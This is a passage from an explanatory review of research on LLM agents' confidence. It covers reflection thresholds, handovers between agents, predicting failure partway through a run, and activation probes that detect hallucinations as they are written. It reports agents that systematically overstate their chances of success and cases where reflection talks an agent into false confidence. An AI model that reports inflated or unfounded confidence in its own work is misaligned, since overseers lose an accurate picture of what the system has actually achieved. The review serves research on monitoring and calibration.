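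In one example, the user asks how many elderly people Japan will have from 2020 to 2050 and how much they might spend. The planner proposes four sub-questions and rates its plan at 0.88, below the threshold of 0.95. In its explanation, it raises five doubts, including that official population figures may need more targeted searches. After reflection, the plan has nine sub-questions, names official sources and is rated 0.96.

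With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, adding the trigger raised the system's overall score from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. The gain came mostly from "insight", which rose by 2.4 points, while comprehensiveness fell by half a point. With GPT-5.1, the system with the trigger scored 52.09. The best commercial system in the comparison scored 49.71.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, so in one of these comparisons it graded its own reports. The team left out the benchmark's citation check. The judge's slightly higher scores therefore don't show that the reports contained fewer hallucinations.

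### The cost of a higher threshold

A higher τ makes the agent reflect more often. Zhang and colleagues compared four thresholds on ALFWorld. These are the results with the full history in memory:

| τ | Steps that triggered a reflection | Number of reflections | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 1,013 | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 1,000 | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 2,097 | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 2,201 | 90.0% |

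The success rates are higher than in the main comparison, presumably because the team used a stronger model here. The paper labels the third column as language-model calls, but each figure matches the number of steps that triggered a reflection. Each reflection needs at least three responses, so the real number of calls must be higher.

The team recommends a τ of about 0.9 as the best trade-off. If the benchmark again had 140 tasks, 0.9 solved six more than 0.85 and three more than 0.95. These differences are too small to show reliably which threshold is best. The effect on reflections is much clearer, since their number more than doubled when τ rose from 0.85 to 0.9. This is probably because models tend to give round numbers. Every rating in the bowl log is a multiple of 0.05, so a small change in τ can affect many steps at once. A developer could instead set τ by weighing the harm of a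 missed error against the wasted effort of a needless reflection.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the method saves money overall because it wastes less work on failed runs, but their figures imply that each success on ALFWorld costs about 20% more. They estimate that the method uses about 1.4 times as many tokens per run, and they define the cost of a success as the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. The success rate rises from 63.6% to 74.3%, a relative increase of 17%, but the relative increase would have to exceed 40% for the cost of a success to fall.

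The method may still save time. On the tasks that both agents solved, the dual-process agent took 13.7 steps on average and ReAct took 16.2. If each step requires waiting for a slow website, taking fewer steps could matter more than using the extra tokens.

### The delusion gap

In the threshold tests, reflection made the agent more confident between 91.5% and 99.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that, for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, reflection often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. They call this the "delusion gap".

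Part of the gap is arithmetic, since successful runs tend to start with high confidence and a rating of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. The harness also selects steps because their ratings are low, so a new rating will tend to be higher even if the new action is no better. But Zhang and colleagues describe cases of false reassurance, in which the agent's confidence is rightly low on a task it can't solve, reflection produces a plausible but wrong explanation, and the rating jumps from 0.5 to 0.9.

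This is a problem for any trigger that relies on the revised rating, because the first rating was the accurate one. In the dual-process method, a high revised rating ends revision, gives the action more weight in the vote and may prevent a reload of the history. The harness also replaces the old rating in memory with the new one, so later steps build on an entry that looks reliable, with no record of the original doubt.

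Repeated revision gives a wrong plan more chances to pass the confidence threshold τ. If a wrong plan has an independent 30% chance of being rated above τ after each revision, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system should confirm that a new plan is better than the old one before switching, though the same model could repeat its mistake in that comparison.

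Despite the delusion gap, the method still rescued four times as many tasks as it spoiled. Confidence at the last step also separated successful runs from failed ones better than it did with ReAct, with an AUROC of 0.968 versus 0.913 on ALFWorld. But by the last step the agent may already have seen whether its plan worked. *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes that final-step confidence separated these ALFWorld runs better than average confidence over the run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that a small untrained agent's confidence ratings during a run were almost useless.

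A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a fixed threshold will work. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey rescaled an agent's stated confidence to match its real success rate more closely. The AUROC hardly changed, but a measure of how well the ratings worked as probabilities changed substantially. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method and on every benchmark, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stated confidence becomes increasingly inflated in agent settings. If ratings rise during a run for reasons unrelated to success, a fixed τ will catch fewer and fewer errors.

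### Handing the task to another agent

An agent with low confidence can also pass the task on. In *MetaCogAgent*, Wang and Shu (2026) built a system of three GPT-4 agents with different instructions, specializing in reasoning, knowledge retrieval and coding. A dispatcher gives them tasks in turn without looking at the content. An agent rates its confidence once, before starting, so the check applies to the whole task and not to each step.

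The system doesn't rely on the stated rating alone. It also keeps a capability profile for each agent, which is a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each type of task:

confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × success rate in the profile

After each task, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the answer was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. An estimate of 0.50 would become 0.55 or 0.45.

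The normal threshold is 0.5. If the stated confidence and the profile differ by more than 0.3, the system adds a fifth of the difference to the threshold. For example, an agent might state a confidence of 0.8 on a type of task where its profile is only 0.1. Its combined confidence is 0.52, which would normally be enough, but the difference of 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.64, so the system looks for another agent.

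In an example from the paper, the coding agent has to write a Python function for the expected value of a geometric distribution and check it against the formula. It states a confidence of 0.45, and its profile for mathematics is 0.27, so its combined confidence is 0.38. The other two agents then rate their own confidence. The reasoning agent gets 0.72 and the retrieval agent 0.21, so the reasoning agent takes over and solves the task. If no agent had reached 0.5, all three would have answered, and a vote weighted by confidence would have decided between their answers.

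Wang and Shu tested MetaCogAgent on 700 tasks that GPT-4 had written and two people had checked. It got 82.4% right, compared with 65.3% for a single agent and 77.1% for a majority vote of all three agents. AutoGen, a framework in which agents work together through conversation, got 73.7%. MetaCogAgent handed over 10.5% of the easy tasks and 41.5% of the hard ones, so its confidence responded to difficulty.

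Some of Wang and Shu's other figures are hard to reconcile. When they switched off the handovers, every agent had to do the tasks it received in turn, as in their round-robin baseline. Yet the system without handovers got 77.3% right and the baseline got 61.8%. The 15.5-point difference has no clear source unless rating a task first makes an agent much better at solving it.

The claimed efficiency is also doubtful. Wang and Shu report 1,382 model calls, 5% fewer than AutoGen's 1,456. But one rating and one answer for each of 700 tasks would already take 1,400 calls, and the 218 handovers needed two more ratings each, so the total should be at least 1,836. They also claim a 13% advantage over AutoGen on tasks that mix several skills, but their accuracy tables imply about 74 right out of 100 for MetaCogAgent and 71 for AutoGen.

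The comparison wasn't quite even, because the profiles learned from the correct answers to the test tasks as the test went on. All the results come from a single run.

Accuracy was highest with the threshold at 0.5 and fell to 78.1% at 0.3 and 79.6% at 0.7. A lower threshold causes fewer handovers, so Wang and Shu get the direction wrong when they attribute the drop at 0.3 to unnecessary handovers. Zhang and colleagues make the same mistake when they suggest lowering the threshold τ to make an agent more cautious before risky actions.

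### Compared with reflection at every step

A simpler design would have the agent check every action, without a threshold. Self-Reflection, the baseline that did this, solved 66.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, while the dual-process version with reflection but no memory solved 72.9%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold because the dual-process version also made three attempts, allowed several rounds of revision and told the model which concerns to address.

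The tests with different thresholds give a better comparison because the reflection itself stayed the same. When τ was lowered from 0.95 to 0.85, the share of steps on which the agent reflected fell from 82.8% to 35.5%, while the share of tasks it solved fell only from 90.0% to 87.9%. Selective reflection therefore appears to save money more than it improves accuracy. The tests did not include a baseline with reflection on randomly chosen steps, similar to the random retries that Cao and colleagues ran.

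Reflecting on every step can also make results worse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a case study in which reflection improved ChatGPT's results on one set of questions and worsened them on another. Reflection tended to hurt when the model's first answers were reliably right and to help on harder questions. This supports skipping reflection on steps the agent is confident about, if confidence is a good guide to which steps are right. The study tested an older model on single questions, so agents with newer models may behave differently.

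MetaCogAgent got 82.4% of tasks right with selective handovers, compared with 77.1% when all three agents solved every task and voted, which is its equivalent of checking everything. A handover also avoids asking an agent to approve its own second attempt. But the task goes to whichever agent has the highest combined confidence, so an overconfident agent can be given tasks it can't do. The profile should correct this over time if the system can find out which answers were right. Because all three agents are GPT-4 with different instructions, a gap in the model's knowledge is likely to affect all of them.

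## Can an agent tell partway through a task that it is failing?

The triggers described so far make an agent reconsider one action or decline a task before starting it. A harness could also estimate, partway through a run, how likely the whole task is to succeed, and stop the run or call a person if the estimate is too low. This would avoid wasted work, but only if the estimates are lower in runs that will fail than in runs that will succeed. The estimates for the two groups barely differ on difficult programming tasks, while on tasks in a simulated household they differ a lot, but mostly near the end of the run.

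### Estimates during a programming task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. The agent reads a description of the problem, explores the code and writes a patch, which on average has to change 107 lines across four files. Tests hidden from the agent then check whether the patch works. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

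A second instance of the same model estimated the agent's chance of success. It could read files and search the code but not change or run anything. The researchers asked for an estimate before the run, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and after the patch was finished. For the mid-run estimates, they gave the second instance the record of the run so far and told it to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion.

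| Model (actual success) | Steps completed | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| | 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 25% | 87% | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| | 50% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 67% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 25% | 58% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| | 50% | 37% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
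| | 75% | 17% | 0.52 | 0.21 |

Six of the nine AUROC values are within 0.03 of chance, and none is above 0.64. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.78 around its 0.64. Gemini's apparent improvement after the first checkpoint may be noise.

Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, a pattern that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop was a poor sign of failure, because the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates even fell slightly further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

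Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's estimates became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. The average estimate moved closer to the true success rate of 35%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.32 to 0.19, but the AUROC was 0.53 at both checkpoints.

### What a stopping rule would do

Suppose a harness stops any run whose estimated chance of success is below 50%. Three-quarters of the way through Claude's runs, the average estimate was 17%. The average for the 27 successful runs was at most about 21%, so at most two in five of them could have had an estimate of 50% or more. The rule would have stopped at least 16 of them at that point. It would also have stopped most of the failing runs, but the remaining runs would probably have succeeded at about the same rate as the full set.

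With Gemini, the same rule would have stopped too few runs. Its average estimate at the first checkpoint was 87%, so at most 26 of its 100 runs could have had estimates below 50%, and at least 74 would have continued. Only 22 runs succeeded in all, so at least 52 of the runs that continued would have failed.

A different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. When the AUROC is 0.52, a rule that stops half of all runs also loses about half of the successes. Stopping half of the runs at random would save about as much money and lose about as many successes.

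A live harness also lacks the total number of steps in a run, which the researchers used to place checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75%. Step 30 could be near the start or the end. If estimates drift down during every run, as Claude's mostly did, a fixed threshold will tend to stop long runs whether or not they are going badly.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The second instance did no better once it could see the finished patch. GPT's average estimate of success was 73%, against an actual rate of 35%. Gemini's was 77% against 22%, and Claude's was 61% against 27%.

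The AUROC was also slightly lower after the run than before it, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. The intervals are wide (for GPT, 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after), so none of these differences is statistically significant. Still, it is surprising that having the finished patch didn't raise the AUROC for any of the three models.

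Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one task, the agent had to add a new dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the exact name of the underlying setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the patch, the second instance found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

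The team then tried an adversarial review prompt, which told the second instance to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. One patch that failed was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results on the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The standard reviewer treated the patch as a small, sensible addition to a list of fields and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the new field out of the results, and gave the patch 25%.

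Across the 100 tasks, bug-hunting lowered the average estimate by 13 to 15 points for each model. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Bug-hunting also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

This improvement could be an illusion. When most patches fail, simply lowering every estimate improves calibration, even if the reviewer has found nothing new. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches:

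| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failing patches | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, bug-hunting lowered all the estimates about equally, so it added no visible information. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more when the patch was bad, as a useful review should. But neither result is secure, because even if bug-hunting didn't help the models tell good patches from bad, differences this large would turn up about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

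The team also corrected GPT's standard estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success on cases with known outcomes. This lowered the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from bug-hunting, but rescaling doesn't help anyone decide which patches to reject.

Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the run improved its calibration, but taking the higher one gave better discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.68. Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the runs, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

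### When the working agent rates itself

The agent doing the work might have information that a second instance can't get from the record. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had working agents estimate their own chance of success. They ran ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older software benchmark. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the harness reported how many the agent had used and prompted it for an estimate. The prompt also stated that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not the agent's ability to solve the task. After the agent submitted its work, the harness prompted it for one final estimate.

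For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for just four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and in some cases worse.

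Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident during the run. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting level as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. For these models, an early check would have been more informative than a late one. Several of them regained some ability to tell successes from failures when the harness prompted them to reflect on the work they had submitted.

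The AUROC figures for late steps are harder to interpret because they mix finished runs with runs still under way. Once an agent had submitted its work, Barkan and colleagues reused its last estimate for every remaining step, up to the limit of 70. A live monitor only has to judge runs that are still under way.

The Sonnet agents grew more confident as they worked, while the second instance of Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident as it read. This may be because an agent counts each edit as progress, while an outside reader sees that the patch still isn't finished. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and prompts, and only Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion, so any of these could explain the difference.

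In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models correct their estimates of success after experiencing failure. They offered each model a series of nine small programming contracts, about half of which it could solve. Each contract paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for code that failed. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with the results of earlier contracts still in its context.

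With few exceptions, each model accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it. Their confidence estimates stayed too high, even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profit, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

This result fits the earlier finding that models can act on their confidence when they have an explicit option to decline. The prompt asked for the estimate and the decision in the same reply, which probably made it easier for the models to keep the two consistent. For a stopping rule, the result suggests that poor estimates are a bigger obstacle than a failure to act on them.

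### Why household tasks give much higher scores

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose dual-process agent reached an AUROC of 0.968 on ALFWorld, the simulated household. Chance can't explain the gap, because the highest upper limit of any interval Kaddour and colleagues report is 0.78.

Part of the explanation is when the score was taken. The 0.968 comes from the agent's confidence at its last step. Zhang and colleagues also scored the same runs by average confidence and by the lowest confidence at any step:

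| Agent and benchmark | AUROC, last step | AUROC, average | AUROC, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, ALFWorld | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| Dual-process, ALFWorld | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 |
| ReAct, WebShop | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
| Dual-process, WebShop | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

The last column is the most relevant to a stopping rule, because a harness that stops a run the first time confidence falls below τ will stop exactly the runs whose lowest confidence is below τ. For ReAct, the plain agent without reflection, lowest confidence separates good runs from bad ones with an AUROC of only 0.667 on ALFWorld and 0.608 on WebShop, the simulated store. These values are close to the best mid-run values on programming tasks. ReAct also reached 0.913 at the last step, so most of the high last-step score doesn't depend on the dual-process method.

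*Last Step Matters* offers further evidence that confidence becomes informative late in a run. Confidence at the last step was on average 15 points higher than over the first 70% of the run when the agent succeeded, and 6 points lower when it failed. This pattern appeared in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes it to agents repeatedly switching between approaches, so that an early rating describes an approach the agent may soon abandon.

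But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates after the work was finished, and those were barely better than chance.

Whether an agent can tell that it is failing probably also depends on the task. An ALFWorld agent's observations show whether it is holding the bowl and has found the lamp. Failed runs often continue to the 50-step limit, by which point the lack of progress is obvious. A programming agent, however, can finish a tidy patch without knowing whether the hidden tests will pass, so the end of its run is much less informative about the result.

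The length of a run can also make an agent's ratings seem to predict failure better than they do. Hathidara measured this on 128 live ALFWorld tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used without further training. Earlier, on recorded runs, its ratings had seemed almost useless, partly because the analysis counted every missing rating as 50%. In the live runs, which had few missing ratings, their AUROC over all steps was 0.740. But a score based only on the step number, with early steps ranked above late ones, reached 0.817, because failed runs last longer and most late steps therefore belong to them.

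In the first three steps, the counter was no better than chance, while the agent's ratings had an AUROC of 0.689. Much of that score came from telling easy tasks from hard ones. When Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC fell to 0.606, and for a larger 14B model it was 0.456. Over the whole run, comparing attempts at the same step of the same task gave an AUROC of 0.633 for the smaller model and 0.616 for the larger one. The agents had only a weak sense that a particular attempt was going badly.

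If a low rating means that the task is hard, restarting with the same model won't help much, and the harness should pass the task to a stronger model or a person. If it means that this attempt has gone wrong, a restart may be enough.

Matsnev found that run length can make even meaningless confidence ratings appear to detect failure. He replaced the agents' real confidence at each step with random numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplied them together to score each run. Every extra step makes the product smaller, so long runs get low scores, and if long runs usually fail, low scores coincide with failure. The effect was weaker on WebShop and small on another benchmark, REAL. The scores in the table above don't use products, but a run's lowest rating also tends to be lower when the run has more ratings. Comparing those scores with step counts on the same runs would show how much they depend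 on length.

It is harder to tell whether the source of the rating matters. Zhang and colleagues had the working agent rate its next action, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance rate the whole task. In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models remained overconfident, even though only GPT rated its own patches higher.

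That test compared different models, not a working agent with a fresh copy of itself. Barkan and colleagues' results suggest that self-rating isn't enough to produce high scores on hidden software tests, since most of their agents discriminated no better at the end than at the start. But they also used different models and a different benchmark. The available data can separate late ratings from early ones, and confidence from step count, because researchers compared each pair on the same runs. Separating the effect of the task from that of the rater would require the same model to work on both kinds of task, with the agent and a second instance rating the same steps.

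### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their final scores on ProgramBench, another benchmark with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average. They often predicted about 80%, even on tasks they had failed, and their predictions barely correlated with their results.

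The same paper includes two later models, which predicted their scores in a separate turn after the work. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its score, and in several runs it predicted more than 90% when it had scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, so overconfidence is no longer universal. But a model that usually underestimates its score can still greatly overestimate it when a run fails. On one task involving the source code of the PHP language, both models recognized that the work had gone badly but still predicted about 70%, when their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

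*Blind Spots* (2026) covers models' estimates of their chances of success, made before the first action, on two sets of tasks in a computer terminal. Every model was overconfident. GLM-5.2 was the closest to accurate, overestimating its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates did.

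*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead estimates a coding agent's success from its internal activations, but each estimate covers a complete run. None of these three papers repeats the mid-run test, so it remains unknown whether newer models are any better at predicting at the halfway point which runs will fail.

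## Can a hallucination be detected while the model is writing it?

A monitor can check a single name or date as the model writes it, whereas an estimate of success for a whole task has to cover many possible mistakes. The usual tool is a probe, which takes little compute because it reads activations the model already produces. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 1 to 7 milliseconds of probe time for answers that took 4.3 seconds to generate.

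Probes detect many invented details in long answers and outperform the main alternatives. But even at a threshold where they wrongly flag one correct detail in ten, they miss about 30% of the invented ones. Results for agents' tool calls are weaker.

### How a probe learns to spot invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had five open-weight models write long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted entities in the last two groups as hallucinations.

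The simplest probe gives each token a risk score:

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

Here h_i is the list of activations at token i, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list w, sums the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ turns this total into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

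The highest score works better than an average because the mistake is often in a single token. If a model wrongly writes "born in 2002", only the final digits may be false. Late in training, the probe therefore learns mainly from the highest-scoring token in each entity. It is trained to give at least one token a high score in each hallucinated entity and to score every token low in entities that aren't hallucinated.

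A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below the probe. Unlike the linear probe, the adapters change the model's answers. With the light constraint the team used in most experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's output, the score was 71.2%, and the AUROC for detecting hallucinations fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

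### Comparison with semantic entropy

The main rival in these tests was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To score an entity, the researchers took the text just before it and sampled ten continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that meant the same thing, and the score was

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of continuations in group c. If all ten agree, H is 0. If all ten differ, H is about 2.3, which suggests that the model is guessing. Ten samples for every entity would make live monitoring slow and expensive.

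These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the recall at a 10% false positive rate.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short quiz answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
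| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. On short answers, simpler measures can match a linear probe. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the spread of the next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

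*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for simple measures. The study tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. In the five largest, the probability the model assigned to its own answer beat the best probe by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC. The probes had far fewer training examples and read only the first few positions of each response, which may explain the difference.

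Asking a model whether its own text contained hallucinations worked poorly on long answers. Obeso and colleagues showed models single sentences from their earlier responses and asked this about each one. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Training the models on this question helped only slightly. The activations therefore contain information about errors that the models' own judgements don't reflect.

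### Mistakes in the labels

Claude's labels are sometimes wrong. To measure how often, the team planted 904 factual errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, but it also labelled 15.8% of the correct entities it checked as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of a sample of 50 entities.

The planted errors that Claude missed would have little direct effect on a probe's test score, because the team scored only the entities Claude had marked, and Claude had not marked these. Its false alarms matter more. Suppose Claude marks 1,000 entities, of which 300 are hallucinated. It labels those 300 correctly but also labels about 111 of the 700 correct ones as hallucinated. A perfect probe would flag only the 300, so measured against Claude's labels, its recall would be 73% and its AUROC 0.87.

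The adapter probe's 72% recall on LongFact may therefore understate how well it detects real hallucinations. But its AUROC of 0.90 is higher than the perfect probe's in this example. That could happen if more than 30% of the entities were hallucinated, or if the probe had learned to repeat Claude's mistakes. Relabelling some answers with the stronger Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two Claude models may make many of the same errors.

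### Moving to new subjects, models and lengths

The training data included no medical answers from HealthBench or mathematics from MATH. The HealthBench results were nearly the same as those on LongFact. The MATH results are more surprising, since a wrong derivation need not contain an invented name or date. For each solution, the researchers compared the highest token score with whether the final answer was right. The probe could distinguish solutions with wrong answers from those with right ones, but the test doesn't show that it can find the faulty line.

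Probes also worked on text from other models. The researchers ran each model's answers through the other four and applied the probes to those models' activations. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's score on its own model's text. The model being probed had not written the answer, so the probe can't rely only on the uncertainty of the model that did. It probably also responds to a mismatch between the text and what the probed model has learned. Probes in larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to recognize a correct but obscure fact.

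The length of the training answers made more difference. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short quiz answers trailed those trained on long answers by about 0.10 in AUROC, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. An agent's plans and reports usually contain several claims at once, so a probe for agents would probably need to be trained on long answers. These are harder to label than quiz answers, because checking one may take dozens of web searches.

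### Stopping or correcting the answer

A harness can use the token scores to interrupt an answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. When any token's score passed a threshold, the harness immediately stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B answered 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

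For 1,000 questions, those percentages mean:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe prevented 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones, or about four errors avoided for each correct answer lost. That trade-off could be worthwhile if errors are dangerous. But the model lost more than half of its correct answers, and half of the answers it still gave were wrong. Long answers would be harder still, since each additional entity is another chance for a false alarm. Obeso and colleagues consider the trade-off impractical for users who expect help as well as accuracy, and they judge the method too unreliable for production.

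A probe can also prompt the model to fix the claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system for Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the estimated risk is high, the model considers the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. The team also used further probes to grade these interventions and trained the model to make better ones.

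Using the best of 32 proposed interventions for each claim, the system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 13 came from hallucinations that the interventions themselves resolved, 10 from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place, and 35 from inserting the interventions into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate. This last effect is the reverse of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which errors in the context led to more errors. The training rewarded good retractions as well as corrections, so part of the gain may come from withdrawing claims rather than correcting them.

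Changing the activations directly has been less successful. Roy and colleagues shifted each model's activations along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, at six strengths. This corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models, which is odd, because even random changes should occasionally correct one. A different intervention might still work, since they shifted only one layer at one position, but for now, detecting an error in the activations doesn't mean that one can correct it there.

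### Following a long chain of reasoning

A reasoning model may write dozens of sentences before it answers, and its argument can go wrong even if none of them contains an invented name. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that updates two scores after every sentence.

The monitor combines the activations of the sentence's tokens into one list of numbers. The last token has about 2.7 times the weight of the first, because later tokens carry more information about the whole sentence. One probe uses this list to compute the sentence score, which is the estimated chance that the sentence introduces something false or unsupported. A second probe uses the list and the sentence score to compute the running score, which estimates whether the reasoning so far has come to depend on a hallucination.

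The two scores can differ when a sentence follows correctly from a false premise, since the sentence score should then be low and the running score high. In training, the team penalized the running score for being lower than the sentence score, but not for being higher. A new error therefore pushes the running score up, and it can stay up while the next few sentences look sound. The team also gave extra weight to the last sentence so that the running score would agree with the final answer by the end.

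The researchers used Claude 4.5 to label more than 200,000 sentences, with the correctness of the final answer as a guide. The first three result columns in this table are AUROC values.

| Model | Sentence score | Running score, all sentences | Running score, last sentence | Accuracy at last sentence | Hallucinated final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 78% | 73% |
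| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 76% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 88% | 48% |

Lu and colleagues report that the monitor classifies 78% of the chains correctly. For Llama, this is only a small improvement over flagging every chain, which would be right about 73% of the time. The result for the DeepSeek model is much stronger, since about half of its final answers were sound.

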